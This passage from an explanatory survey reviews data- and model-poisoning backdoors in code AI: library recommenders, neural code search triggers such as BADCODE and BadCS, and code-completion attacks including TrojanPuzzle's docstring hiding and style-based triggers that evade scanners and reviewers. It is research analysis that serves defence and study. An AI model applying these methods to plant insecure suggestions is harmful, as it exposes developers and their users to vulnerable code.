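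These systems represent a project as a row of ones and zeros, with a 1 for each library it uses. In each fake project, the team put a 1 for the library they wanted to promote and for a few real libraries, which they called fillers. They picked the fillers at random from the most popular libraries so that the fake project would resemble as many real ones as possible. For example, if a real project uses a test framework, a logger and a JSON parser, a fake project with those three libraries and the attacker's looks like a close match with one extra library.

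The data covered 1,200 projects and 13,497 libraries. For each test, the team gave the recommender half of a project's libraries and asked for more. With six fillers in each fake project and recommendations based on the 20 most similar projects, the attacker's library appeared in the first ten suggestions this often:

| Recommender | 5% fake projects | 10% fake projects |
|---|---|---|
| LibRec | 31.6% | 54.7% |
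| CrossRec | 20.7% | 45.7% |

These hit ratios are several times the share of fake projects, so they can't come only from fake projects that already list the library. The attack therefore affected many real projects, which makes this evidence stronger than the results for PAM and FOCUS.

The attack usually worked better when the recommender consulted more neighbours, because each extra neighbour could be a fake project. When LibRec used only the five most similar projects, its hit ratio with 5% fake projects was 17.7%. If neighbours were chosen at random, the chance of including at least one fake project would be about 23% with five neighbours and 64% with 20. This calculation is only rough, because real neighbours are chosen by similarity and one fake project may not be enough to get the library into the first ten.

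The best number of fillers is less clear. The team concluded that CrossRec was more vulnerable to fake projects with few libraries, and LibRec to fake projects with many. The CrossRec finding holds mainly when the system considers few neighbours. With 10% fake projects and five neighbours, its hit ratio fell from 35.6% with three fillers to 21.0% with ten. With 20 neighbours, it stayed between 42% and 46%. The LibRec results for eight and ten fillers are hard to trust because several are identical for 5% and 10% fake projects.

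The attack hardly affected the recommenders' ordinary performance, measured by how often at least one suggestion matched a library the project really used. Adding the fake projects changed this rate by an average of 2.6% for LibRec and 2% for CrossRec, so an operator who monitored only accuracy would probably not notice the attack.

A developer still has to decide to adopt a recommended library. Di Sipio mentions a real malicious package that imitated the name of the library "jellyfish" by replacing the first l with a capital I. A developer who sees such a name among otherwise sensible suggestions may not look closely. The developer also has to call the library's functions, so an attacker might try to poison an API recommender as well.

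### What popularity does for the attacker

Library recommenders already suggest popular libraries too often. In 2023, Nguyen, Rubei and colleagues, in *Dealing with Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems for Third-party Libraries*, ran CrossRec on 5,200 projects with half of each project's libraries hidden. CrossRec suggested a MySQL connector to 1,065 projects, but only 97 had it among their hidden libraries. It might have been useful to some of the others, but many probably didn't need it. CrossRec never suggested simple-jndi, although that library was hidden from seven projects and eight projects in the training data used it.

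This bias makes it harder for an attacker to get a new malicious library recommended. If only eight fake projects used the library, it would probably be recommended no more often than simple-jndi. But once the attacker has made it common enough, the bias leads the recommender to suggest it even to projects that have no use for it. The study doesn't show how common the library must be. The ten rarest libraries it lists each appeared in at most 12 training projects and received almost no recommendations, while the ten most popular each appeared in at least 410.

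With 5% fake projects, the fake library in the 2021 experiment already appeared in about 60 projects. Of the 13,497 real libraries, 10,212 appeared in only one project, so the fake library was more common than at least three-quarters of them.

LibRec, which had the higher hit ratios in the comparison above, also had the stronger bias toward popular libraries. Nguyen and colleagues counted the most frequent fifth of libraries as popular, and nearly all of LibRec's suggestions came from that group. CrossRec suggested a few more rare libraries, particularly in longer lists. This fits the idea that popularity bias helps an attacker who can create enough fake projects, but the comparison can't prove it because the two recommenders also differ in other ways.

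Reducing the bias might make smaller attacks possible. Nguyen and colleagues tried reordering the suggestions by a score that combines how likely the project is to use a library with a bonus for variety:

$$\text{score} = (1-\gamma) \times \text{likelihood} + \gamma \times \text{bonus}$$

They set γ to 0.2. In an invented example, a popular library has a likelihood of 0.50 and no bonus, while a rare one has a likelihood of 0.45 and a bonus of 0.40. The popular library scores 0.40 and the rare one 0.44, so the rare one moves ahead. The reordering increased the number of rare but relevant libraries in the results and slightly lowered precision and recall. A malicious library with only a few fake projects would also count as rare and receive the bonus, though the team didn't test this.

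However, reordering can't help a library that isn't on the list. On the dataset of 1,200 projects, LibRec suggested no rare libraries, even far down its list. The recommender LibSeek deals with the bias earlier, by giving less popular libraries more weight when it makes predictions. It suggested a wider range of libraries, but on the 5,200 projects only 3.1% of its suggestions were correct, compared with 34.2% for CrossRec.

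### Recommenders that choose among cloud services

The term "API recommender" can also mean a system that helps a developer choose between online services, such as two that turn addresses into map coordinates. These systems use measurements such as response time instead of learning from code. They keep a table of users and services, and use the experience of similar users to predict how well a service will work for a given user.

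An attacker can poison such a table by adding fake users. For example, suppose three honest users report that a service takes 200 milliseconds to respond. The attacker creates two users who agree with them about every other service but report 20 milliseconds for this one. If the system gives all five users the same weight, it predicts 128 milliseconds instead of 200.

This attack is similar to the usual one on online shops. *Poisoning Attacks against Recommender Systems* (2024) describes early attacks that followed a fixed strategy for creating fake profiles and adding them to the system. Nguyen and colleagues couldn't reuse those methods directly on library recommenders, because the methods were designed for ratings with several levels, while a project either uses a library or doesn't.

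A fake project is also easier to inspect than a fake measurement, because anyone can read its code. A measurement is just a number, and the operator would have to test the service to know whether it was false. But a poisoned code recommender may put harmful code into the program itself, while a poisoned service recommender leads a developer to a bad service that can be replaced later.

### Is it realistic to poison 10% of the data?

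An attacker would have no chance of supplying 10% of all the code on GitHub. Di Sipio says that judging whether a real attack is feasible was outside the scope of the API study, which assumed that the attacker had already gotten fake data into the collection. Criminals have filled GitHub with malicious repositories before, but Di Sipio notes that they were not trying to attack recommenders.

But recommenders learn from much smaller collections. *Development of recommendation systems for software engineering* (2021) explains that FOCUS needed projects with a particular configuration file, which left one of its datasets with just 610 Java projects. An attacker would have to add 68 fake projects for them to make up 10% of the resulting collection, or 134 with the 1,200 projects of the library study. Someone who can create projects automatically could realistically add that many. A company could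 avoid the problem by training a recommender only on its own trusted code, though Di Sipio argues that a tool with broad coverage can hardly avoid using public repositories.

Filtering which projects enter the collection can help or hinder an attacker. If an operator accepts only projects with many stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes, the collection shrinks and the attacker needs fewer projects. Each one then needs many stars, but attackers have already used fake accounts to star malicious repositories. Removing forks and near-duplicates would be a greater obstacle to an attacker who copies real projects. The Android apps in the API study also came from a collection that links code on GitHub to apps on Google Play, which has its own controls on submissions.

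The assumption about methods may be harder to defend than the 10%. In every test of the API study, the fake call appeared in at least 40% of the methods in each poisoned app. A person who opened such a project would probably notice, although a program that only collects calls might not. The experiment also altered apps already in the dataset. An outsider who copies an app can't remove the original, so the recommender would still find the original, which has the same calls without the fake ones. For both reasons, a real attack with the same number of projects could be less effective than the experiment.

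Neither study tested poisoning rates below 5%. An attacker with a narrow target may not need a high rate across the whole collection, because the attack depends on the share of poisoned projects among those the recommender consults for that target. If only one genuine project uses a library, four fake ones would supply 80% of the examples of how to use it but make up only 0.3% of a collection of 1,200 projects. About three-quarters of the libraries in the 2021 library study were that rare. The attack would take little effort, but it would also reach few developers, since hardly anyone uses such a library and a recommender biased towards popular libraries would rarely suggest it to anyone else.

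## Backdoors in neural code search

As the OAuthLib example showed, a backdoor in neural code search can use a harmless fragment in a name to move a vulnerable function up the results when a query contains the target word. In *You See What I Want You to See*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) described what they believed to be the first backdoor attack of this kind.

### How the attack works

The attacker first chooses a target word that many developers will type. In the Python part of Husain and colleagues' CodeSearchNet dataset, "file" appears in about 6% of the descriptions and "return" in about 12%.

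The attacker then prepares training pairs whose descriptions contain the target word and adds a trigger to the code in each. Suppose the target word is "file" and the trigger is the name fragment `rb`. In a function described as "count the lines in a file", the attacker might rename the variable `total` to `total_rb`. The function still counts lines correctly, so its description is still accurate.

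Next, the operator collects the poisoned and clean pairs together and trains the encoders to match each description with its own code. If only one of ten descriptions contains "file" and only one of the ten snippets contains `rb`, the model can match those two from those tokens alone. Over thousands of such pairs, it learns this shortcut alongside the ordinary relationships between descriptions and code.

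Finally, the attacker adds `rb` to a name in a vulnerable function and publishes the function where the search engine will index it. The function needs no description because the code encoder takes only code as input. When a developer's query contains "file", the function's score goes up.

Because the vulnerability is separate from the trigger, the poisoned training functions don't need to contain a vulnerability, and an operator who scanned them for security bugs might find nothing wrong.

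Wan and colleagues considered two flaws that an attacker might promote this way: leaving a file open after writing to it, and passing a user's text to an operating system command. In one example, they rewrote a file-deletion function to run a system command. The attack moved the function from ninth place to first.

### Measuring a rise in the ranking

Researchers measure the attacker's success in two ways. Let *Q* be the set of test queries, *s′* the snippet with the trigger, and |*S*| the number of results in the full list. The average normalized rank is

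$$\text{ANR} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{i=1}^{|Q|} \frac{\text{Rank}(Q_i, s')}{|S|}$$

A lower value is better for the attacker. The attack success rate at *k* is the share of queries for which the snippet reaches the first *k* results:

$$\text{ASR@}k = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{i=1}^{|Q|} \mathbb{1}\left[\text{Rank}(Q_i, s') \le k\right]$$

The bracketed term counts as 1 if the condition is true and 0 if it is false.

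Two attacks with the same average normalized rank can have very different success rates. Suppose an attacker's snippet ranks 1st for one query and 221st for another, in lists of 1,000 results. Its average normalized rank is 11.1%, and its success rate at 10 is 50%. If the snippet ranked 111th both times, the average would be the same, but the success rate would be zero.

Mean reciprocal rank measures how well the engine still answers ordinary queries, using the position of the correct snippet *ŝ*:

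$$\text{MRR} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{i=1}^{|Q|} \frac{1}{\text{Rank}(Q_i, \hat{s})}$$

If a search engine ranks the correct answers to three queries 1st, 2nd and 4th, its score is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4)/3, or about 0.58. An engine that always ranks the correct answer first scores 1.

### The first attack and its best result

The trigger in the 2022 attack was a few lines of logging code inside a loop that never runs. One version used the same lines every time, and the other used a small set of rules to vary the details at random. Wan and colleagues added the fixed version to every training function whose description contained "file". These functions made up 6.2% of the data. To test the attack, they took the snippet halfway down each result list, added the trigger and ranked it again.

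The attack targeted three search models. The first, BiRNN, used an older type of neural network that reads text in both directions. The second used a Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and was trained only on the search data. The third started from CodeBERT, which had already been trained on a large body of code.

| Search model | MRR before the attack | Average normalized rank before | Average normalized rank after | Snippets in the first five after |
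|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiRNN | 0.19 | 50.37% | 4.43% | 72.96% |
| Transformer | 0.58 | 48.86% | 7.91% | 5.21% |
| CodeBERT | 0.93 | 43.81% | 29.07% | 0.00% |

The paper's abstract gives the result for BiRNN, where the snippets rose from 50% of the way down the results to 4.43%. But BiRNN was by far the worst of the three models at finding the right code, and few developers would use a search engine with its score of 0.19. With CodeBERT, the most accurate model, none of the snippets reached the first five results.

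Wan and colleagues concluded that CodeBERT was relatively robust, but their other tests make this less certain. When the target word was "data", the same trigger raised snippets to an average rank of 13.8% on CodeBERT, though not into the first five results. The results for "file" were erratic. Across four poisoning rates rising from 1.6% to 6.2%, the average rank on CodeBERT went from 45.3% to 39.3%, back to 44.2%, and then to 29.1%. More poisoned data should help the attacker, so some of this variation probably comes from chance differences between training runs, and small differences between attacks therefore don't mean much.

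The trigger had the opposite effect on queries without the target word. On BiRNN, it moved snippets down the ranking from 47.85% to 82.68%. This makes sense because during training, a snippet with the trigger was the wrong answer to every query that didn't mention "file". The lower ranking also makes the attack harder to notice, since the vulnerable function is less likely to be seen in unrelated searches.

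### Triggers hidden in names

Several lines of logging code that never run look odd, especially in a two-line function. BADCODE, the attack Sun and colleagues used in the OAuthLib example, instead adds a short fragment to the name of either the function or its least-used variable, to change the code as little as possible.

The choice of fragment matters a great deal. BADCODE lists the words and word pieces that often occur in functions described with the target word, then removes those that are also common in functions described with other frequent query words. For "file", this rules out pieces such as `name`, `get` and `error`. Among those left are `rb` and `wb`, which Python programmers write when they open a file to read or write binary data. The model can already learn some association between these pieces and files from ordinary code, so the poisoned pairs only have to strengthen it.

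Sun and colleagues tested this reasoning on CodeBERT with "file" as the target. With four random fragments, snippets ranked on average 44.87% of the way down the search results, compared with 49.39% for four common fragments and 21.27% for four chosen by BADCODE.

The main experiment used the target words "file", "data" and "return", with poisoning rates of about 5% to 12% depending on the word. It covered CodeBERT and CodeT5, another model trained in advance on code. The averages over both models and all three words were as follows:

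| Trigger | Average normalized rank | Snippets in the first five | MRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 47.36% | not given | 0.928 |
| Logging code, always the same | 27.72% | 0.03% | 0.924 |
| Logging code, varied at random | 31.42% | 0.00% | 0.925 |
| BADCODE, one fragment per target word | 11.13% | 1.58% | 0.923 |
| BADCODE, five fragments mixed | 23.24% | 0.00% | 0.918 |

BADCODE with a single fragment did much better than the earlier attack and hardly affected ordinary searches, but the comparison somewhat favours it. Sun and colleagues tried five fragments for each word on CodeBERT and used only the best result for each word in the average. The average rank over all 15 fragments was 17.94%, which is still better than the 29.35% average for the fixed logging code on the same model and words. A real attacker could also try several fragments, but would have to train a model for each one.

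The earlier attack also did worse in this comparison than in its original tests. With "data" as the target word on CodeBERT, Sun and colleagues measured 27.71% for the fixed logging code, while Wan and colleagues had reported 13.8% at the same poisoning rate. BADCODE scored 16.38%, which is better than the first figure but worse than the second. For "file", BADCODE's 10.42% is clearly better than either team's figure for the logging code, so its advantage is probably real but may depend on the target word.

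*Hidden Backdoor Attack against Neural Code Search Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024), from the same group, extends BADCODE under the name HiBadCode and tests it on more models. On two models trained only on the search data, its advantage over the fixed logging code almost disappeared, with average ranks of 6.41% and 6.58% respectively. The attack also worked on Java code and on a model that processes program structure as a graph, with average ranks of 13.34% and 14.93% respectively.

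The group also attacked search engines built on three larger code models, SantaCoder, StarCoderBase and DeepSeek-Coder, using versions with 1 to 1.3 billion parameters. The attack raised snippets to an average position 14% to 16% of the way down the results, but fewer than one in 1,000 reached the first five. These models are small by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about engines built on much larger ones.

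### Would a developer ever see the result?

An average rank of 11.13% is about 111th place in a list of 1,000 results, and few people read that far. In Husain and colleagues' index of about 6 million functions, it is about 670,000th place. Only 1.58% of BADCODE's snippets reached the first five results, and even in its best case, "return" on CodeT5, only 5.80% did.

The starting point explains part of this. A snippet halfway down the list usually has nothing to do with the query. A developer who wants to read a spreadsheet file won't copy a function that draws a circle, however high it ranks. Starting from the middle is a good way to compare the strength of two triggers, but a sensible attacker would choose a vulnerable function that already does roughly what the query describes.

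Sun and colleagues therefore ran a second test, adding the trigger to the snippet ranked 11th, just below the ten results that a search engine typically shows. BADCODE moved 78.75% of these snippets into the top ten and 40.06% into the top five. The earlier attack moved 64.90% into the top ten and 20.75% into the top five.

This is a more realistic test, but it lacks a control. For the snippets that started halfway down, Sun and colleagues also reported a clean model's average, 47.36%. They gave no such figure for the snippets in 11th place, which had to rise only one place to count as a success in the first ten. Changing a name slightly alters a snippet's vector even in a clean model, so some of these snippets would have moved up without any attack.

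If the edit alone moved half of the snippets up, the backdoor would have added about 29 percentage points for BADCODE and 15 for the earlier attack. The real share could be higher or lower than half. In a clean model, snippets from the middle of the list had an average rank of 41.77% with `wb` in a name, but 54.14% with `num`, a fragment chosen for "data". Adding the same fragments to the same snippets and ranking them with a clean model would be enough to determine the real share.

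The top-five results are better evidence, because a small change to a name is less likely to move a snippet from 11th to 5th by chance. BADCODE also did this about twice as often as the earlier attack, so it probably does help a vulnerable function that is already close to the top, as in the OAuthLib case.

### Could a programmer spot the trigger?

Sun and colleagues asked six computer science undergraduates to find the poisoned functions. For each attack, the students saw 100 snippets, 25 of which contained a trigger. Three students had learned about backdoors in image models and three about backdoors in text models, and a majority vote decided each group's answer.

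The group that knew about text backdoors found all 25 functions with the randomly varied logging code and raised one false alarm. For BADCODE, each group found only 8 to 10 of the 25. The study summarizes this with the F1 score, which combines precision *P* (the share of flagged snippets that really are poisoned) with recall *R* (the share of poisoned snippets that the students flagged):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

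The F1 scores were 0.87 and 0.98 for the logging code and between 0.35 and 0.46 for BADCODE. A student who labelled all 100 snippets as poisoned would score 0.40, with a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 1. The students did better than random guessing on BADCODE, since 38% to 55% of the snippets they flagged were poisoned, compared with 25% of the whole set. They were more likely to notice the trigger in long functions and in variables with unusually long or short names.

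Six students are too few to give precise figures. According to the instructions in Chen and colleagues' HiBadCode paper, they also had only one hour for three sets of 100 snippets, or 12 seconds per snippet. Professional reviewers with more time might do better. But the students knew that a quarter of the snippets were poisoned, while a developer looking for a quick answer has no reason to suspect anything.

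The students also judged each function separately, whereas someone who examined the whole training set might notice thousands of names ending in the same odd fragment. Mixing five fragments makes this pattern weaker but also weakens the attack, which then has an average rank of 23.24%. Two automatic detectors run on the whole set missed most of the poisoned functions.

### How much data the attacker needs

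In the main experiments, every training function whose description contained the target word carried the trigger. For "file", 25,761 of 412,178 Python functions carried it. An outsider couldn't poison all of these functions, because most belong to other people and their clean versions would remain in the data.

Lower poisoning rates are more realistic, but they weaken the attack. When Sun and colleagues poisoned about 6,400 of the "file" functions, a quarter of the total, the average rank of BADCODE's snippets on CodeBERT was 31.61%, and none reached the top five. With half of the functions poisoned, the average was 21.86%. An attacker who created fake accounts to publish and promote repositories, as Wan and colleagues suggest, would still have to get thousands of functions into the training set.

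Rare target words are even harder to attack. Chen and colleagues tested HiBadCode on "specified", "type", "class" and "add", which each appear in 2.3% to 2.9% of the descriptions. Even when they poisoned every matching function, the average rank was 46.19%, barely better than a clean model's 47.90%. They concluded that words in fewer than 3% of descriptions hardly work as targets. But "file" gave a moderate result when only 1.6% of the training data carried the trigger, so the word and the fragment must matter as well as the number of poisoned functions.

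HiBadCode avoids this problem by making altered copies of the matching pairs. It rewords the descriptions, for example by translating them into German and back, and edits the code without changing what it does. This raised the number of poisoned pairs to 20,608 for each of the four rare words, or 5% of the data. The average rank improved to 12.92%, and 2.36% of the snippets reached the first five. The experiment added the copies to a finished dataset, but an operator who removes near-duplicates, as Husain and colleagues did, might discard many of them.

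Given these results, the word "return" may account for much of the effect attributed to "URI" in the OAuthLib example. Sun and colleagues named "URI" as the target word, but it appears in only 0.22% of the Python descriptions, or about 900 training functions. To reach 5%, an attacker would need about 23 versions of each. The query also contained "return", one of the most common words in the data, and the fragment in the vulnerable function, `sh`, is one of the five that the team tested for "return".

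### An attacker who controls the training

In the attacks described so far, the attacker could change the training data but not the training process. *BadCS* (Qi, Yang and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who controls both, such as someone who trains a search model and then gives it to others. The attack moved the snippet ranked 500th into the top five in 80.93% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, language and trigger, compared with 0.02% to 9.22% for ordinary data poisoning.

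The first of BadCS's two changes is to pair descriptions with code that doesn't match them. For example, the attacker might add "file" to the description "convert a string to a number" and pair it with a function that draws a circle and contains the trigger. In a matching pair, the model can learn from everything the description and code have in common, but here the only link is between the added word and the trigger, so the model has to learn it.

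The second change uses a clean search model as a teacher. For ordinary queries, the new model learns to copy the teacher's scores, which keeps it accurate. For queries with the target word, the attacker changes the scores before the new model copies them. If *y* is the list of the teacher's scores, the new score for snippet *c* is

$$r(y)_c = \begin{cases} \alpha \max(y) & \text{if } c \text{ contains the trigger} \\ y_c & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

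Qi and colleagues set α to 1.5. Suppose the teacher gives three snippets scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, and the third contains the trigger. Its score becomes 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 and the other two scores stay the same, so the third snippet now ranks first.

The backdoored models were usually slightly better at ordinary searches than the clean ones. On Java, for instance, the mean reciprocal rank of a GraphCodeBERT engine rose from about 0.855 to 0.861. A company that compared search models only by accuracy might choose a backdoored one.

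An attacker may not need to control the training to achieve this success. When Qi and colleagues used the mismatched pairs without the teacher, 92.90% to 99.96% of the snippets still ranked in the top five on BiRNN and the Transformer. An attacker could publish such pairs without access to the training process. But the team reported this test only for those two models, with 10% of the training data poisoned. The pairs would also be easier to detect than BADCODE's, because anyone who read the description and the code together would see that they don't match.

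Mismatched pairs also let the attacker target rare words, because the attacker can add the word to as many descriptions as necessary. The main BadCS tests used "pyx2obj" for Python and "voters" for Java, each found in only about 0.1% of the descriptions. In the full attack on BiRNN and the Transformer, rare and common words worked about equally well.

Using ordinary poisoning with the same kind of trigger, Wan and colleagues got 72.96% of their snippets into the top five results on BiRNN, but Qi and colleagues managed only 0.04%. The BiRNN that Qi and colleagues attacked was much better at search, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.59 instead of 0.19. They also found that ordinary poisoning raised snippets further on CodeBERT, to a rank of 7.63%, than on BiRNN, where they stayed at 41.28%. Wan and colleagues had found the reverse. The two teams used different target words, training settings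 and versions of the dataset, so the cause is unclear, but it would be unwise to rely on a model's pre-training as protection.

### Does clean training data protect the user?

Most companies build a search model by downloading an encoder such as CodeBERT and fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for their own task. Poisoned pairs are not a threat to a company that instead trains its model from scratch on clean data.

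*Training on Clean Data but Getting Backdoored Models!* (2026) describes an attack on this first stage. The attacker plants a backdoor in the encoder and publishes the encoder. A user who downloads it and fine-tunes it on clean data still gets a backdoored model. In tests with three popular encoders and three software engineering tasks, the average attack success rate was as high as 91.62%, while ordinary performance fell by 1.26%. These figures aren't specific to code search, so they can't be compared with the top-five rates of the other attacks.

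A backdoor can survive fine-tuning if the clean examples never contain the trigger, because training on them doesn't directly correct the model's response to it. Fine-tuning might weaken the backdoor by accident, but the high success rate shows that users can't count on this.

Users therefore need an encoder from a trustworthy source as well as clean fine-tuning data. This attacker has to persuade people to download a particular encoder, rather than slip thousands of functions into someone else's dataset. To exploit the backdoor in a search engine, the attacker would still have to get a vulnerable function with the trigger into the search index.

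## Poisoned code completion and code generation

An attacker targeting a code completion model only has to make the model assign a higher probability to an insecure option than to a safe one when the developer is choosing between them. The model writes code itself, so the attacker doesn't have to plant a vulnerable function in a search index.

Suppose a Python developer wants to encrypt a message with AES, a standard cipher, and has typed `AES.new(key, AES.MODE_`. The next few letters select the encryption mode. In CBC mode, the encryption of each block depends on the blocks before it, while ECB mode encrypts each block separately, so identical blocks still look identical after encryption and an eavesdropper can see where the message repeats.

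Training pushes a model towards the frequencies in its data. Say that *s* honest files choose the safe option in a certain context, *b* honest files choose the insecure one, and the attacker adds *k* files that also choose the insecure one. A model that learned these frequencies perfectly would give the insecure option a probability of

$$\frac{b+k}{s+b+k}$$

With *s* = 95 and *b* = 5, the insecure option's share is 5% before the attack. Adding 100 poisoned files raises it to 52.5%, which makes the insecure option the first suggestion. Files that never encrypt anything don't appear in the formula, so adding a million of them wouldn't protect the model. Real networks also generalize from similar contexts, so the formula is only a rough guide.

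### The first attack on code completion

In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) carried out this kind of attack on two code completers trained on 2,800 popular Python repositories. One used GPT-2, an early language model that reads code as plain text. The other, Pythia, used an older type of network that reads a program's parsed structure and predicts only method and attribute names.

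They tried to promote three insecure choices: ECB mode, the outdated connection protocol SSLv3, and a low number of iterations when a program turns a password into an encryption key, which makes the password easier to guess. The trigger in each case was any ordinary code where a developer makes that choice.

The team built the poisoned files by collecting lines of public code that set an encryption mode, changing the mode to ECB, and inserting each line into an otherwise normal file. Most attacks used 800 such files. The files had to follow Python's grammar, but they didn't have to work, because training doesn't run the code.

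The team tested ordinary data poisoning and a stronger attack, model poisoning, in which the attacker trains the finished model further on the files, as someone who supplies the model to a company could do. With GPT-2, the insecure option became the first suggestion this often:

| Insecure option | Before the attack | After data poisoning | After model poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECB mode | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
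| SSLv3 | 2.2% | 90.5% | 93.0% |
| Low iteration count | 0.6% | 77.4% | 100.0% |

These rates are high partly because the completer had few suggestions to choose from. For the first two options, the simulated completer considered only attributes of the relevant module. ECB was also among the first five suggestions in every test file before the attack. The poisoning moved an existing suggestion up the list, much as a backdoor in code search moves up a function that is already in the index.

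Pythia was harder to poison than GPT-2. Data poisoning made it suggest SSLv3 first 39.5% of the time, but never made it suggest ECB first. Neither model lost accuracy on other completions. GPT-2's first five suggestions included the correct answer 92.7% of the time before the attack and 92.6% to 92.9% after data poisoning.

Only about 2% of the 2,800 repositories in the training collection, or roughly 56, chose an AES mode. The attacker's 800 files therefore probably outnumbered the unpoisoned examples, which would explain why the attack on GPT-2 worked so well. An attacker might need more poisoned files if the collection had many more unpoisoned examples of the same choice.

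The attacker also has to get the 800 files into the collection. Operators often select repositories by their GitHub stars, and Schuster and colleagues found that 600 stars were enough to put a Python repository in the top 5,000. Several websites claim to sell stars. The poisoned files totaled about 180,000 lines, which would make a single repository unusually large, but an attacker could spread them over several.

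### Aiming at one developer or project

An attacker may want the insecure suggestion to appear only for one company or project, which can be identified by features of its code. Many organizations begin their files with their own copyright notice, some programmers put their name at the top, and most files in a project may import a module that hardly anyone else uses. Schuster and colleagues wrote a program that finds such features in a target's public files and discards any that also occur in a sample of other people's files.

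The attacker then prepares one set of files that contain the target's feature and use ECB, and another set that lack the feature and use CBC. The model learns to suggest ECB when the feature is present and CBC when it isn't.

One of the targets was basicRAT, a research tool for controlling a computer remotely. Its files open with an arrangement of a comment and blank lines that occurs in about 0.1% of repositories. Before the attack, GPT-2 gave CBC a probability of 91.7% and ECB 3.8%. After model poisoning, it gave ECB 100.0%. In four files from other projects, the average probability of ECB fell from 5.2% to 0.7%, so an auditor who tested only other projects' code would have found the poisoned model safer than the clean one.

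This precision mostly disappeared when the attacker could only add training data. Across ten target repositories, model poisoning made ECB the first suggestion in 73.6% of the targets' files and 0.3% of other files. With data poisoning, which the team tested on nine of the ten repositories, the figures were 49.5% and 22.0%, even though the team used 3,000 files of each kind. Pythia was again different. After data poisoning, it suggested SSLv3 first in 96.7% of the targets' files and 11.7% of others.

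The team tested the attack on the same files it had taken the features from. In practice, the attack would depend on the developer's future files containing the same notice or import. That seems reasonable to expect of a copyright notice, which a company may put in every file for years.

### Hiding the insecure code from a scanner

Before training a model, an operator can search the training data for known insecure code. Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) tried this in *TrojanPuzzle* using Semgrep, a program that looks for such patterns. For one type of vulnerability, an existing Semgrep rule found every file poisoned by Schuster's method. The researchers then designed two attacks to evade this kind of search.

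COVERT, the simpler attack, puts the whole poisoned file inside a docstring, the text block where Python programmers describe their code. Security scanners usually skip docstrings because Python doesn't run them, but a language model trains on them like any other text. An operator can still find the poison by searching all the text for the insecure call.

TrojanPuzzle leaves part of that call out of the training data. For example, a library's insecure function might be `quick.parse`, and programs that use it might normally have the word `parse` in an import line near the top. The attacker writes one file that imports `apple` and calls `quick.apple`, another that imports `river` and calls `quick.river`, and so on. The model learns to copy the word from the import line into the call. When a developer's file imports `parse`, the model suggests `quick.parse`, although those two words never appeared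 together in the poisoned files.

The experiment used CodeGen, a family of code models, and four types of vulnerability. The team fine-tuned a version with 350 million parameters on 80,000 Python files, of which 160 were poisoned, or 0.2%. For each vulnerability, it then asked the model to complete 40 unseen files and counted how many got the attacker's insecure code at least once:

| Attack | Where the insecure call appears in the training data | Within 10 suggestions | Within 50 suggestions |
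|---|---|---|---|
| Schuster's method | In the code | 41.88% | 56.88% |
| COVERT | In a docstring | 41.25% | 54.58% |
| TrojanPuzzle | In a docstring, with part missing | 20.42% | 38.54% |

Moving the poison into docstrings barely weakened the attack, but hiding part of the call halved its success rate within ten suggestions. TrojanPuzzle still had an effect, because before fine-tuning the model produced the corresponding weaknesses within ten suggestions for only 3.75% of the files on average.

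The risk is lower than these figures for a developer who sees only one suggestion. If 20.42% of files get at least one insecure suggestion in ten, the average chance that a single suggestion is insecure is between about 2% and 20%. It is near 2% if the insecure suggestions are spread evenly over the files, and near 20% if a few files get them every time.

TrojanPuzzle also depends on the developer's file containing the missing piece. That was true of 98% of the relevant files for one web page vulnerability, but only 37% for one database query vulnerability. The attacks were still weakest on the web page vulnerability. Aghakhani and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of its insecure call, which they found only seven times in 18,310 repositories. A rare choice has few clean examples to outnumber, but the counting formula doesn't account for the possibility that the model has been trained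 on too little of the insecure code to write it.

### When the developer supplies the trigger

It is difficult to insert a trigger into a code completion model's input, because that input is the developer's own unfinished code. An attacker who could edit that code could often insert the vulnerability directly and wouldn't need a backdoor.

*Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) uses the layout of the developer's code as the trigger. Many Python programmers use a formatter, a program that adjusts spacing and line breaks. One formatter might keep a function's arguments on one line, while another puts each argument on its own line. The code behaves the same either way. After some exclusions, 68% of the 100 most popular Python repositories on GitHub require contributors to follow a particular style.

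The attacker in this study controls the training, adds the backdoor to a free code model, and publishes it as a secure model that matches the developer's style. A developer who downloads the model and uses the right formatter triggers the backdoor with every file.

Tran and colleagues had a language model write about 120,000 Python programs, some secure and some with one of five types of vulnerability. They used CodeQL, a program that searches code for security flaws, to identify which were secure and which were vulnerable. They also collected over 100,000 real programs and put them into five common styles.

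Training had two stages. The first taught the model to complete the real programs in the style of the surrounding code, because ordinary code models were largely insensitive to style. The second used pairs of examples in which code in the trigger style continued with a vulnerable function and code without that style continued with a secure one. When the team combined the two datasets in a single stage, the model didn't learn the backdoor.

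The main tests used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model with 32 billion parameters, and the style of a formatter called Yapf. The table shows how often CodeQL found the intended vulnerability when the model completed real programs that dealt with the relevant task:

| Vulnerability | Poisoned model, Yapf style | Poisoned model, unformatted code | Original model, Yapf style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to check input | 90.9% | 5.8% | 3.4% |
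| Opening files outside the intended folder | 64.8% | 5.4% | 3.5% |
| Running a user's text as a system command | 80.9% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| Letting a user's script into a web page | 95.2% | 9.5% | 0.3% |
| Running a user's text as a database command | 35.3% | 1.1% | 4.2% |

The attack also worked on three other models, including one with 70 billion parameters. The effect is far too large to be chance, but CodeQL both selected the vulnerable training examples and evaluated the results, so the model learned to write code that CodeQL flags. Some of those flaws may be hard to exploit in practice. The low figures in the third column are for unformatted code, so they may not hold for a developer who uses a different formatter.

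Developers could notice that the poisoned model they downloaded performs worse if they compared it with the free model it came from, although many would not make that comparison. According to the abstract, the attack lowers performance by less than 5% on two standard sets of programming exercises. But the results show a loss of 2.5 to 11.6 percentage points on one set, where the original model solved 85.4%, and 6.1 to 9.8 points on the other.

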